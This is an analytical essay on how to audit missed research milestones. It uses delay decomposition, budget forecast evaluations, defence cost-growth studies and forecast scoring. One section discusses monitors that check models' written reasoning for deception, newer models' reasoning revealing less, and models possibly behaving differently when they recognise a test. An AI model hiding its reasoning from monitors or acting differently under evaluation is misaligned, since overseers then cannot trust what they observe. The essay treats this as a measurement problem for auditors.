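| | Old model | New model | Cost of the harder model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| New method | 92% | 75% | 17 points |
| Gain from the new method | 12 points | 15 points | |

The new method is better on both models. The headline figure fell five points, from 80% to 75%, because the newer model lowered detection by more than the new method raised it. The change can be broken down in either order. Improving the method first adds 12 points, and switching to the new model then takes away 17. Switching models first takes away 20 points, and improving the method then adds 15.

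The two orders give different figures because the new method loses less when the model gets harder, perhaps because the team designed it with such models in mind. Neither order is the correct one, so an accurate summary is "The method improved by 12 to 15 points."

Most teams publish only the 80% and the 75%. Adding the old method's 60% on the new model is enough to calculate one of the two routes. That figure is usually the easier of the two missing ones to get, provided the team kept its code. The new method's 92% on the old model requires access to that model, which its developer may have withdrawn. A team that expects to be judged on its progress should therefore run its new method on the old model while it still can.

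Whether the team met its goal also depends on which model in the grid counts. If it promised to catch 90% of planted problems in "frontier models", it succeeded on the model that was at the frontier when it made the promise and failed on the one at the frontier now. If the announcement made clear that the goal would also cover later frontier models, the team missed it. If the announcement named the old model, the team met it. If it did neither, the auditor should report both results. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the method today needs the 75% result, whatever the team originally meant, because people are now using the newer model.

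### Written reasoning that reveals less

Developers may already face this problem in practice. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use monitors, often other AI models, to check it for signs of cheating or deception. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that the written reasoning of newer models reveals less of their thinking. An unchanged monitor would then catch fewer problems with each new model, as the old method does in the grid.

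To explain a missed milestone, an auditor needs to know the size of the change as well as its direction. The size has to be measured with the same monitor on the same tasks for both models. Otherwise a company that weakened its monitor to save money could blame the models, or a company that improved its monitor could get no credit.

Even a drop measured with good controls can be hard to interpret. A stronger model may solve an easy test problem without writing down any steps, much as an adult adds 7 and 8 without counting. Its written reasoning on that problem would reveal less, but it might still have to write out its steps on the long, difficult tasks where developers worry most about deception. The test would then exaggerate the loss. It could also understate the loss if the model behaves more openly when it recognises a test. Running the comparison on tasks of several difficulties would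 help with the exaggeration but not the understatement.

### Should the team have expected stronger models?

Construction firms face a similar problem with prices. A contractor that signs a three-year contract knows that steel may become more expensive, but not by how much. An escalation clause ties part of the contract price to a published steel price index. If a $10 million contract includes $4 million of steel and the index rises by 30%, the client pays another $1.2 million. If the contractor uses more steel than it estimated, the client pays nothing for the extra steel, because the clause covers only changes in the market price.

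Without such a clause, a sensible contractor allows for inflation in the bid. A contractor that allowed for a 10% rise could call only the other 20 points, or $0.8 million, a surprise. The same applies to a research team that forecasts rapid progress in AI. OpenAI's Superalignment plan started from the premise that models would become much smarter than people, so OpenAI can't excuse missing its goal by saying that models have become more capable. At most, it could argue that they improved faster than it expected.

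Some evidence suggests that progress was faster than a careful forecaster would have predicted. According to Cotra, who works at METR, time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 through 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over a 24-month project, the old rate gives 3.4 doublings, or roughly an elevenfold increase, and the new rate gives 6.7, or roughly a hundredfold increase. A team that planned on the old rate, but saw the new one throughout the project, would have expected about half the doublings that occurred.

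Suppose that happened to the team in the grid, whose old method lost 20 points on the new model. If the method loses the same number of points with each doubling, the team should have expected to lose about 10 of them, and only the other 10 are a surprise. But that assumption is very uncertain. Fithian's result gives reason to doubt that doublings are equal steps even for the software tasks they measure, and nobody has shown that models become harder to inspect in proportion to the length of the programming tasks they can do. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and it cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

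This team could get a better index by running its old method on each new model. If the method's catch rate fell from 80% to 74% and then 69% on the first two releases, the team had good reason to expect a further fall on the third. To use this as an escalation clause, the team would publish the expected decline with its original forecast and treat only the difference between the expected and actual declines as a surprise. The adjustment should work in both directions, so that a team whose models turn out easier to inspect than it expected doesn't get credit for a better method.

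Forecasters can also be too quick to decide that a trend has surprised them. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By early March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". In November METR published a figure of up to 27 hours, which is close to her original guess. That figure comes from a harder set of tasks than the one she had in mind, so the match could be partly luck. METR would need to link the two sets before anyone could score her forecast properly.

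## Calculating how much each cause contributed

The lie detector was a year late, and the auditor could attribute three months to added work, six to discovered work and three to estimating error. Adding up the causes like this works when each one accounts for a separate block of time. But a team often has more to do than it planned and also works more slowly than it planned. The extra work then takes longer too, so some of the delay comes from both causes together.

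### Splitting a 22-month delay

Suppose a team breaks its goal into 10 subproblems and plans to solve them one after another, at two months each. It actually has to solve 14, and each takes three months. The work takes 42 months instead of the planned 20, so the team finishes 22 months late.

Call the planned number of subproblems S₀ and the planned months for each one u₀, so the planned time is S₀ × u₀. The actual time is S₁ × u₁. Now write each actual figure as the planned one plus an increase: S₁ = S₀ + a, and u₁ = u₀ + b. Here a is four subproblems and b is one month. Multiplying out gives

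S₁u₁ = S₀u₀ + a·u₀ + S₀·b + a·b

The term S₀u₀ is the plan, so the other three terms make up the delay.

| Part of the delay | Formula | Calculation | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: more subproblems, at the planned pace | a·u₀ | 4 × 2 | 8 |
| Estimating: the planned subproblems, at a slower pace | S₀·b | 10 × 1 | 10 |
| Interaction: the slower pace on the extra subproblems | a·b | 4 × 1 | 4 |

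The plan can be drawn as a rectangle 10 wide and 2 high, and the actual project as one 14 wide and 3 high. The larger rectangle has an extra strip down the side, an extra strip along the top, and a corner where the strips meet, which represents the four-month interaction. The team would have avoided those four months by either keeping to its original ten subproblems or working at the pace it planned.

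### Who gets the four months

If the auditor counts the extra subproblems at the planned two months each, they account for 8 of the 22 months, or 36%. At the actual three months each, they account for 12, or 55%. The project is the same in both calculations, which differ only in whether the auditor assumes the team took on the extra work before or after it slowed down.

One solution is to average each cause's contribution over the two orders. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a group's winnings by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. Economists now use the same method to divide a result among its causes, and *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) explains how. The extra subproblems add 8 months if they come before the slowdown and 12 if they come after, so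 their Shapley average is 10 months, or 45%. The slowdown adds 14 months if it comes second and 10 if it comes first, so its average is 12 months, or 55%. With two causes, this method splits the interaction equally between them.

Audoly and colleagues note that this is the only method with these four properties: the parts add up to the total, the order makes no difference, a cause that never affects the result gets nothing, and the parts scale in step with the result. These are good reasons to use the method as a convention, but they don't show that the extra subproblems really caused 45% of the delay.

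Some questions have a definite answer without averaging. Estimating error is measured against the original goal. The original ten subproblems would have taken 30 months at the actual pace instead of 20, so the estimating error is 10 months. If a manager asks how much time the four extra subproblems added, the answer is the other 12 months. The average is more useful to someone who wants a single general figure and has no reason to prefer either order of calculation.

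All these figures assume that the extra subproblems took as long as the planned ones, which the auditor can check if the team recorded its time. Suppose the original ten took 22 months in total and the four extra ones took 20. Then the team's estimate for the planned work was nearly right, and the extra work accounts for 91% of the delay. If the original ten took 38 months and the four extra ones took only four, the extra work accounts for 18%. Both cases average three months per subproblem across 14 subproblems, so an auditor who has the detailed records should use them instead of the formula.

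### When classification matters more than the formula

So far the calculation has treated all four extra subproblems as changes to the goal. Suppose instead that only one was added work, which the team's director asked for, and the other three were discovered work, which the original goal had always required. At the Shapley average of 2.5 months per subproblem, the added one accounts for 2.5 months of the delay and the discovered ones for 7.5 months.

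People dispute whether discovered work counts as a forecasting error. If it does, the changed-goal share falls from 45% to 11%, a drop of 34 percentage points, while switching between the two rates moved the share by only 18 points. An auditor with limited time should therefore find out what the original acceptance test required before considering the averaging. If the director had asked for all four, nobody could call them discovered work, and only the choice of rate would be in dispute.

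### How budget forecasters restate old forecasts

Official budget forecasters deal with changed goals every year, because governments alter taxes and spending after a forecast comes out. Before judging an old forecast, they adjust it to include the estimated effect of those later decisions. The difference between the adjusted forecast and the actual result is then closer to the forecasting error.

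The *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK government's official forecaster, divides the gap between forecast and outcome into four parts. Policy changes are decisions that ministers announced after the forecast. Economic factors include surprises such as higher inflation. Classification changes happen when an item moves into or out of the public sector, or from one budget to another. Forecasting differences are whatever is left, including faults in the models.

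In March 2023 the office forecast that the government would borrow £85 billion in 2024-25, but it borrowed £152 billion. The table shows how far spending and receipts were above or below the forecast, in billions of pounds. Subtracting the difference in receipts from the difference in spending gives the effect on borrowing.

| Cause | Spending | Receipts | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy changes | +32 | −22 | +53 |
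| Economic factors | +40 | +68 | −28 |
| Classification changes | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Forecasting differences | +29 | −10 | +39 |
| Total | +101 | +35 | +66 |

Some figures differ by one because of rounding. Policy changes account for about four-fifths of the borrowing miss, mainly because ministers gave departments more money and cut National Insurance, a tax on earnings. The remaining £13 billion makes the forecast look better than it was. Inflation was higher than the office expected, which raised tax receipts more than spending and hid much of a £39 billion forecasting difference. An auditor who reported only the £13 billion would miss both errors.

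The office records each policy change at the cost it estimated when ministers announced the change. If a tax cut turns out to cost more, the office counts the excess as a forecasting difference. For the team with the 14 subproblems, the equivalent is attributing two months to each extra subproblem and treating the remaining 14 months as error. Research teams could do the same by writing down how long they expect each new task to take when they add it. The auditor would attribute that estimate to the change, and any overrun to the team's forecasting.

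Moving work between categories can also look like a forecasting error. The UK Treasury reclassified about £45 billion of funding for the Scottish government from one part of the budget to another. This explains more than half of the £80 billion by which the March 2023 forecast underestimated departmental budgets, but it did not change total spending or borrowing. Similarly, a research team that moves a task from one milestone to another will seem late on one and early on the other.

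The Office for Budget Responsibility also evaluated a scenario from July 2020, but left part of the breakdown blank. It had no conversion factors that matched the scenario, so it couldn't reliably separate the economy's effect on tax receipts from other forecasting differences. It still reported the total error and the effect of policy.

In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (2026) adjusts its old projections for laws that Congress passed later. As in the UK, any mistake in the estimated cost of a law counts as a projection error. The US office differs in how it treats changes that the administration makes without new legislation. By convention, it counts most of their effects as its own errors, since they can be hard to separate from everything else.

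In 2025 that convention made a large difference. The administration raised tariffs, and customs duties brought in $195 billion instead of the projected $76 billion. By the usual measure, the office's June 2024 projection overestimated the 2025 deficit by $214 billion, or 0.7% of GDP. Without customs duties, the overestimate was $95 billion, or 0.3%. The office's January 2025 projection overestimated the deficit by $101 billion with customs duties included, but underestimated it by $13 billion without them. Leaving out customs duties is a rough correction, because tariffs also affect other taxes.

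### Work that happens in parallel

The formula measures months of work, which equal months of delay only if a single team works on one subproblem at a time. If several groups share the 14 subproblems, 22 extra months of work might delay the result by much less than 22 months.

Suppose a team needs 14 months to build a detector and 10 months to collect a test set. It plans to do both at once and then spend four months on final tests, finishing in month 18. The detector and the final tests form the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. The test set has four months of float, meaning it could arrive four months late without delaying the finish.

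Only delays on the critical path make a project late, and courts expect contractors to show that their delays were on it. Florida Construction Legal Updates' *Proving the Elements of a Constructive Acceleration Claim* describes a 2025 case in which a contractor argued that its delay was excusable but did no critical path analysis. The US Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals held that general allegations of delay are not enough.

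The critical path can also change during a project. The Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), a British guide to such disputes, describes "windows" methods that allow for this. The analyst divides the project into periods and works out which tasks were critical in each period and how far the end date moved, then looks through the records for causes. The periods are typically months if the builder updated its schedule regularly. Otherwise, the analyst can divide the project at milestones or major events, which would suit most research teams better.

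Suppose the detector team ran into two problems.

| Period | What happened | Expected finish | Delay from this period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | Work on the detector fell two months behind | Month 20 | 2 months |
| Months 7–12 | Managers added Chinese, and the test set needed nine more months | Month 23 | 3 months |
| Months 13–23 | Everything went as expected | Month 23 | None |

The Chinese version added nine months of work but only three months of delay, because the detector was by then due in month 16 and the test set could run six months late without delaying anything else.

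Another method is to remove one problem at a time and calculate when the project would have finished. Without the Chinese version, it would have finished in month 20, three months sooner. Without the slow work on the detector, it would still have finished in month 23, because everyone would have been waiting for the test set. This method attributes three months of the delay to the Chinese version, none to the slow work, and leaves two months unassigned. The Shapley average attributes four months to the Chinese version and one to the slow work.

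So the slow work on the detector caused two months of delay, one month or none, depending on the method. Alvarez & Marsal's *Why Experts Often Disagree* (2026) points out that delay experts can study the same records and reach different conclusions without any of them being wrong or biased. The Society of Construction Law no longer prefers any single method for analysis long after the event, and recommends that the two sides try to agree on one before they start. An auditor working alone should at least choose the method before calculating anything. The windows method is probably the best default for research, because the auditor takes events in the order they happened and judges what was critical at the time.

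### Two causes at the same time

When two problems overlap and either one would have made the project late, lawyers call it concurrent delay. The Society of Construction Law gives the example of a builder whose own problem will make a project five weeks late, moving completion from 21 January to 25 February. A few weeks after that problem arises, the client orders a change that would by itself have delayed completion from 1 to 14 February.

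Some older English appeal cases can support the view that both sides caused those two weeks of delay. The society recommends treating the builder as the only cause, because the client's change made the project no later than it already was. Lower courts have recently taken the same view. By this reasoning, a research team that is already going to be five months late can't blame two months of the delay on a side task its managers added, if the task fits inside the existing delay.

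True concurrency, where both problems start and take effect at the same time, is rare. It could happen if a client fails to open the site on a day when the builder has no workers ready. The society says the builder should then get extra time but can't recover costs it would have had to pay anyway. The extra time protects the builder from penalties for lateness.

Suppose a research project's chips arrive three months late, and the team also needs three extra months to write the software that will run on them. The auditor should write "three months, for which either cause was enough" rather than assign a month and a half to each. The society also warns that delay analysis is rarely accurate to within a few days, even with a builder's records. Research records are usually less detailed, so it may be impossible to tell which of two causes came first when they seem to start a few weeks apart.

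### Cut scope

Teams also drop subproblems. Suppose a team planned to solve 10 subproblems in two months each, but solved only eight and took three months on each. It finished in 24 months instead of 20. Solving all 10 at that pace would have taken 30 months, so the estimating error added 10 months and dropping two subproblems saved six.

These figures make no sense as percentages, because the estimating error would account for 250% of the delay and the cut in scope for −150%. Audoly and colleagues warn that shares can mislead when some parts are negative. The auditor should instead report each cause's contribution in months, with a plus or minus sign.

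If the team had cut its list to six subproblems, it would have finished in 18 months, two months early. The estimating error would still have been 10 months, but nobody would have looked for it.

### Withdrawn resources

Missing staff or computers can be a third factor in the formula. Return to the team that needed 42 months for its 14 subproblems, and suppose that it had only 80% of the researchers it was promised. If its speed is proportional to its size, a full team would have needed 2.4 months for each subproblem, not three. The actual time is then

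14 × 2.4 ÷ 0.8 = 42 months

There are now three causes, which the auditor could introduce in six orders. Averaged over all six, the extra subproblems account for about 10 months of the delay, the missing researchers for 7 and the underestimated work for 5. Scope still accounts for 45% of the delay, but the share due to poor estimating has fallen from 55% to 25%. Someone who didn't know about the missing researchers would have blamed the team's forecasting for more than twice as much of the delay.

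The auditor needs to check the assumption about speed in every case. A team that loses a fifth of its researchers might slow by less than a fifth if those researchers weren't doing critical work. A chip shortage might not affect small experiments but could make a large one impossible. The auditor also needs to know how much was promised, and OpenAI's Superalignment pledge was too vague to establish that.

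A team that is waiting for resources may also slow down its other work, since finishing that work early would gain nothing. Contractors call this pacing, and the Society of Construction Law recommends that a contractor who intends to do it tell the client and explain why. A research team should likewise record the decision and the reason for it in a dated note. Otherwise an auditor will later find two late tasks and may blame the team for both.

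### Unfinished milestones

When a team hasn't finished, the auditor can give only a minimum for the estimating error. Suppose the team planned 20 months for 10 subproblems and has solved eight after 30 months, with the promised resources and no change of scope. The error is at least 10 months. Teams may leave the hardest subproblems until last, so adding another seven and a half months for the remaining two, based on the average pace so far, may be wrong.

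If the team gives up in month 12, after solving four of the ten subproblems, the auditor can't give even a minimum for the total overrun. Those four were forecast to take eight months, so the team was four months behind, but the other six might have been easy enough for it to catch up. The auditor can report that the finished part ran 50% over, and should put "unknown" for the whole.

When a construction delay is ongoing, the Society of Construction Law recommends extending the deadline to cover the effect that people can already predict, then reviewing the extension at intervals. Later reviews can increase the extension but normally can't reduce it, so the builder can plan around the new date. An auditor of research has no such reason to keep an earlier estimate, and should lower it if the team catches up.

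### Scoring forecasts that give a probability

These calculations treat the forecast as a single date. If the team gave itself only a 70% chance of finishing within 20 months, one miss is weak evidence of bad judgement, and an auditor can calculate how weak that evidence is.

Suppose an auditor is trying to decide whether a team is well calibrated, and so misses 30% of the forecasts it makes with 70% confidence, or overconfident, and misses half of them. If the auditor initially considers both equally likely, a single miss raises the probability of overconfidence from 50% to about 63%. Five misses in a row would raise it to about 93%.

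The usual measure for several forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. The team's score is the average over all its forecasts, and lower is better.

A team that makes ten forecasts at 70% and succeeds seven times scores 0.21. If it succeeds only four times, it scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by saying 50% every time. A team that believes it has a 70% chance but says 90% worsens its expected score from 0.21 to 0.25.

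Teams also score better when they can tell easy goals from hard ones. Suppose another team gives a 95% chance to seven goals that succeed and a 10% chance to three that fail. It has the same number of successes as the team that said 70% every time, but it scores about 0.005. Its forecasts are much more useful to anyone deciding which results to rely on.

Changed goals can distort these scores badly. Suppose that of ten goals at 70%, the team meets six, misses one and abandons three. If the auditor leaves out the abandoned goals, the team has met six out of seven and scores 0.15. If the auditor counts them as failures, the team scores 0.25, no better than if it had said 50% every time. The auditor should count them as failures when judging whether the public could rely on the team's promises, since the team didn't deliver what it announced. When judging the team's forecasting skill, the auditor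 should give a range, because nobody knows how the three would have turned out. The score would be 0.13 if all three had succeeded and 0.25 if all three had failed. Leaving them out would be the worst choice, because teams tend to abandon goals that are going badly.

Ten forecasts may also provide less evidence than they appear to. If one chip shortage delayed all ten projects, the team had bad luck only once. Forecasts in words, such as the "moderate confidence" in Anthropic's roadmap, can't be scored until someone turns them into numbers. The company has to do this before the result is known, because an auditor who decides afterwards that "moderate" meant 60% is partly inventing the forecast.

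### Reporting a range

For the project that took 42 months instead of 20, the auditor could publish the following table. It assumes that the team worked on one subproblem at a time with all the resources it was promised, that all 14 subproblems took equally long, and that three of the extra ones were discovered and one was added.

| Part of the delay | Months | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total, measured from the original date | 22 | 100% |
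| Added work | 2 to 3 | 9 to 14% |
| Discovered work | 6 to 9 | 27 to 41% |
| Slower pace than planned | 10 to 14 | 45 to 64% |
| Withdrawn resources | 0 | 0% |
| **Changed goal, counting only added work** | 2 to 3 | 9 to 14% |
| **Changed goal, counting discovered work too** | 8 to 12 | 36 to 55% |

The low figures for added and discovered work use the planned two months per subproblem, and the high ones use the actual three. The figure for the slower pace is lowest when those two are highest, so the parts always add up to 22 months. The last two rows regroup the earlier ones, so adding them to the total would count the same months twice.

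The auditor should publish the assumptions with the table, along with the stated forecast's probability if it included one, and say which assumptions the records support. Below the table, the auditor should summarize the result in a sentence that can be quoted without misleading anyone, such as "The project was 22 months late, and changes to the goal account for 2 to 12 of those months, depending mainly on how one counts three subproblems that the plan left out." If the records can't support even a range that wide, the auditor should give the total delay and leave the other lines blank.

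## What other fields found when they divided their overruns

The US Defense Department has for decades kept records detailed enough to divide cost overruns by cause, which few research teams do. It sends Congress a Selected Acquisition Report on each major weapons programme, listing the changes in expected cost since the baseline and the reason for each. Researchers have used these reports to work out how much of the growth came from changes to the order and how much from bad estimates. One study attributes more than two-thirds of the growth to decisions, while another attributes about two-thirds to mistakes. Much of the difference arises because the studies don't count the same things as decisions.

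### RAND's 35 programmes

Bolten, Leonard and colleagues analysed 35 mature programmes in *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth* (2008), a report for the US research organisation RAND. They chose programmes similar in type and complexity to those the Air Force manages, and sorted the cost growth into errors in estimation and scheduling, government decisions, financial matters and miscellaneous causes. On average, with every programme weighted equally, government decisions accounted for more than two-thirds of the growth in total cost.

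The study's abstract lists quantity changes at 22%, requirements growth at 13%, schedule changes at 9% and cost estimation at 10%, but doesn't say what these are percentages of. They are probably percentages of the baseline cost, so quantity changes would have added $22 million to a programme with a $100 million baseline. Decisions account for a little over two-thirds of the growth, and financial and miscellaneous causes for less than 4%, which leaves about a quarter or more for errors. If the listed figures were also shares of the growth, cost estimation would be less than half of the errors, yet the abstract calls it the only large contributor among them.

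*Why System Costs Go Sky High* (2008), an article on Military.com, reported that quantity changes explained 22% of "all cases of runaway costs", as if RAND had counted programmes. It also reported that technical challenges raised costs less than 4% of the time, but RAND's abstract gives that figure for financial and miscellaneous causes. A reader who relied on the article could wrongly conclude that technical surprises hardly matter and apply that assumption to research.

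The ratios between the percentages are the same whatever the percentages refer to. Quantity has no clear equivalent in research, because a team that has learned how to detect lies doesn't need to learn it again for each customer. A decision to stretch the schedule doesn't change the goal either. RAND did not publish the ratios below, which come from dividing the figures in its abstract.

| Decisions included | Decisions | Cost estimation | Ratio |
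|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity, requirements and schedule | 44 | 10 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Requirements and schedule | 22 | 10 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Requirements only | 13 | 10 | 1.3 to 1 |

The last row comes closest to comparing changed goals with estimating error, and the two are nearly equal. The row may understate estimating error, because the figure of 10 leaves out smaller errors, such as mistakes in scheduling.

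An earlier RAND study, *An Analysis of Weapon System Cost Growth* (Drezner, Jarvaise and colleagues, 1993), removed the effects of quantity and inflation because estimators could not reasonably have foreseen them. The remaining growth averaged about 20% in 128 programmes that were at least three years into full-scale development. Smaller and older programmes tended to have more growth, but no single factor explained much of the variation.

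### Nine systems, reclassified

The official reports sort cost changes into categories that don't separate decisions from mistakes. A "support" change, for example, could mean that the Army had decided to buy more spare parts or had underestimated the cost of the original ones. In the early 1990s the Defense Department therefore asked the services to label each change in old reports as a decision or a mistake.

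In *A Quantitative Analysis of Factors Affecting Weapon System Cost Growth*, a 1994 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Pannell analysed the first nine Army and Navy systems. He adjusted for inflation and quantity, and measured growth in procurement costs as a percentage of each system's whole baseline. Overall growth was 10.8%, of which decisions contributed 7.5 points and mistakes 3.3, a ratio of 2.3 to 1.

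That ratio gives expensive systems more weight. The next table shows how the ratio changes with other choices. The last two rows follow from the thesis's data but do not appear in the thesis.

| Method | Decisions | Mistakes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by cost | 7.5% | 3.3% | 2.3 to 1 for decisions |
| Every system counts equally | 4.0% | 7.4% | 1.8 to 1 for mistakes |
| Every system counts equally, without the CH/MH-53 helicopter | 8.3% | 1.2% | About 7 to 1 for decisions |
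| Weighted by cost, counting only decisions to change requirements | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.2 to 1 for mistakes |

One helicopter reverses the result in the second row. Mistakes added 58% to its baseline cost, mostly because it was more expensive to build than expected, while decisions about spares and support took off about 30%. The weighted average also depends heavily on one programme, the DDG-51 destroyer, which supplies 8.1 of the 10.8 points. Pannell preferred weighting by cost because he wanted to know what was happening to the defence budget. Equal weighting is better for learning how forecasts usually turn out, but with only nine forecasts, the median is safer. The median system had growth of 7.3% from decisions and 0.9% from mistakes.

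The last row matters most for research. More than four-fifths of the growth from decisions came from changes to schedules and management, mainly procurement delays, which Pannell could not fully explain. Some of these changes may have followed from changes in requirements. If none did, changed goals account for only 1.5 of the 10.8 points, and we can learn little about them from the finding that decisions outweigh mistakes.

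"Mistake" is also a broad category here. It was meant to cover everything the acquisition system as a whole should have anticipated, including weapons that turned out heavier than planned and delays from technical problems. Most discovered work would therefore count as a mistake, as Flyvbjerg's side of the transport dispute would prefer.

Pannell called his results tentative, with good reason. His first statistical test of the difference between decisions and mistakes gave a p-value of 0.13. The second test, which his stated method required for borderline results, gave 0.096, which he counted as significant. He also left out the seventh year of an Army radio programme, when a decision to cut the programme reduced its cost by 78% of the baseline, because he considered the cut untypical. The services had labelled their own cost changes, and Pannell reports no check of the labels by a second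 set of coders.

### A later study blames the baselines

McNicol (2018), in *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, found roughly the opposite, with mistakes adding about twice as much to costs as programme changes did. He studied 45 programmes that entered full-scale development between fiscal years 1987 and 2002 and were complete by the end of 2016. Their cost per unit, adjusted for quantity, grew by 37% on average. About 25 percentage points came from mistakes and 12 from programme changes.

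McNicol's split relies on a database that the Pentagon's programme analysis office built over 20 years from 1989, which probably grew out of the reclassification that Pannell used. But McNicol counts only decisions to buy more or less capability as programme changes. This definition is close to the last row of Pannell's table, where changed requirements make up 31% of the two figures combined, compared with 32% for programme changes in McNicol's study. The match is partly luck, because Pannell looked only at procurement costs and that row leaves out schedule changes. Still, the two studies' findings differ much less than their headline results imply.

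McNicol attributes about 21 of the 25 points to unrealistic baselines and at most about four to poor management and outside events. He estimated these shares by comparing programmes approved when budgets were tight with programmes approved when money was plentiful. Programmes approved under tight budgets had high cost growth mainly if they were still running when budgets rose again.

This pattern has two possible explanations. Officials may have approved these programmes on unrealistically low estimates and later used the extra money to pay for what they had originally promised, which would be a forecasting error. Or the first plans may have been honest but modest, and officials added features once they could afford them, which would be a changed goal. The total cost rises in both cases. A related paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, where McNicol worked, adjusts unit costs for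 quantity but not for capability, so its totals alone cannot separate the two. McNicol needed the Pentagon's database because separating them requires a record of what each programme originally promised.

McNicol also discusses an objection to calling all this cost growth. Suppose the contract describes a Cadillac but the budget only covers a Chevrolet. If the government eventually pays for the Cadillac, the car may have cost little more than it always would have, and officials have only admitted the price late. McNicol largely accepts this, but points out that finding the missing money disrupts other programmes. Research announcements can have the same mismatch, as when a company promises to solve a huge problem and assigns five people to it. The auditor should record both the promise and the staffing before deciding whether the team later changed its goal.

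### Why these proportions do not carry over to research

Defence has unusually good records, but they don't provide a stable proportion, such as one-third for changed goals, that could be applied to alignment research. Depending on the definitions and the averaging, the same nine systems give anything from 2 to 1 in favour of mistakes to 7 to 1 in favour of decisions.

Other summaries combine categories that an auditor needs to keep apart. The Defense Business Board's *Addressing the Root Causes of Acquisition Cost Growth* (2008) attributes more than 80% of cost growth from 2000 to 2007 to estimating, engineering and schedule changes together. An estimating change may be an error, while an engineering change may be a new requirement, so the combined figure doesn't show how much growth came from each. Five programmes accounted for more than half of the growth, so the figure mostly describes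 those five.

Cost breakdowns for road projects can also mix changed goals with forecasting errors. The National Academies reviewed Boston's Big Dig, which moved a main city road underground. An analysis cited in the review attributes about 28% of the cost increase to added scope and to unplanned spending on protecting the environment and keeping traffic moving. Added scope is a changed goal, but a project that digs up the middle of a city needed some way to keep traffic moving from the start. Using the 28% as the share for changed goals would therefore count some discovered work as added work.

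Even a clear division between changed goals and forecasting errors would be hard to apply to alignment research, because the baselines are set at different stages. McNicol measured weapons programs from the start of full-scale development, by which point engineers have usually studied several designs and tested the important parts. Alignment teams often announce goals before they know which methods might work, so their forecasts should contain more error. But their goals are also vaguer and easier to change, so it isn't clear whether forecasting errors or changed goals would account for the larger share.

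These studies also included only weapons programmes that survived. McNicol's 45 programmes were all complete, so each had a final cost to compare with its baseline. A research team that never solves its problem has no such figure, and dropping such teams from the sample would remove many of the largest forecasting errors. Weapons programmes also depend on yearly budgets from Congress, which can delay them for reasons unrelated to the weapon. A company's research team faces different pressures, such as a product launch that needs the same chips.

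### Software: the answer depends on the method

All these studies had written reasons for each change. When researchers have to ask people instead, the answers depend on whom they ask and how. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold designed their 2004 software study to test this. They interviewed people in different roles, collected project reports, and looked for statistical links between the projects' characteristics and the size of their errors.

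The reasons found for overruns depended heavily on the respondent's role, how the information was collected and the type of analysis. This casts doubt on earlier research, which had mostly asked only project managers. A manager responsible for an estimate can see that a client kept changing its mind, but may not see, or want to say, that the estimate was too low from the start. A developer may know that it was too low without knowing what the client asked for.

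The methods also differ in what they can detect. A report on one project can identify a task that everyone forgot, but it takes data from many projects to show that a certain kind of estimator is usually less accurate. Statistics can find such a pattern, but only among characteristics that somebody recorded and that vary between projects. If every client at a company pushes for low estimates, client pressure will have no statistical link to error, however much error it causes. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold therefore recommended using all three methods and interviewing people in every relevant role.

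### Students and their theses

People can misjudge their own delays even when they have no reason to protect their reputations. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published experiments on the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a task to take less time than similar tasks have taken before. In one, 37 psychology students predicted when they would finish their final-year theses.

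| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Prediction if everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Best guess | 33.9 |
| Prediction if everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the students finished by the date they had given as their best guess. On average, they took a week longer than their worst-case estimate.

A thesis can change along the way, so these figures don't prove that optimism caused the whole gap. A later experiment gives better evidence, because it used a short computer assignment that left little room for a changed goal. Students in one group recalled how such assignments had gone before, then described how this one could plausibly go the same way. Their predictions were not too optimistic, but those of a group that only recalled past assignments were.

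People's explanations for their past delays suggest why. They tended to blame causes that were external, temporary and specific to the occasion, such as a computer breaking down. A delay caused by a broken computer last year seems irrelevant to this year's forecast. They explained other people's delays this way less often. A research team can therefore sincerely describe each of five missed deadlines as a one-off and learn nothing from any of them. An auditor who reads the five explanations together can see that something goes wrong every time, even though the cause differs.

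Outsiders are biased too, since observers overestimated how long other people would take. An auditor may therefore be too quick to blame poor forecasting when the goal really did change, and should test that suspicion as carefully as the team's excuses.

### How experts explain failed forecasts

Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, studied people with more at stake. From the 1980s to the early 2000s he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, on questions such as whether the Soviet Communist Party would stay in power. When he went back to experts whose forecasts had failed, many argued that they had not really been wrong. He called their arguments belief system defences, and most of them have a counterpart in research.

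| Defence | How a research team might put it | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast were never met | "We never got the compute" | Assumptions and resources stated in the original announcement |
| Something unforeseeable intervened | "The company was reorganised" | Progress before the event |
| It almost happened | "We were one experiment away" | Results dated before the deadline |
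| It will still happen, only later | "The approach works but needs another year" | A new forecast with a date and a test |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Aiming too low would have been worse" | A stated reason, from before the deadline, for aiming high |
| An unlikely outcome occurred | "We only ever gave it 70%" | The probability as first published |

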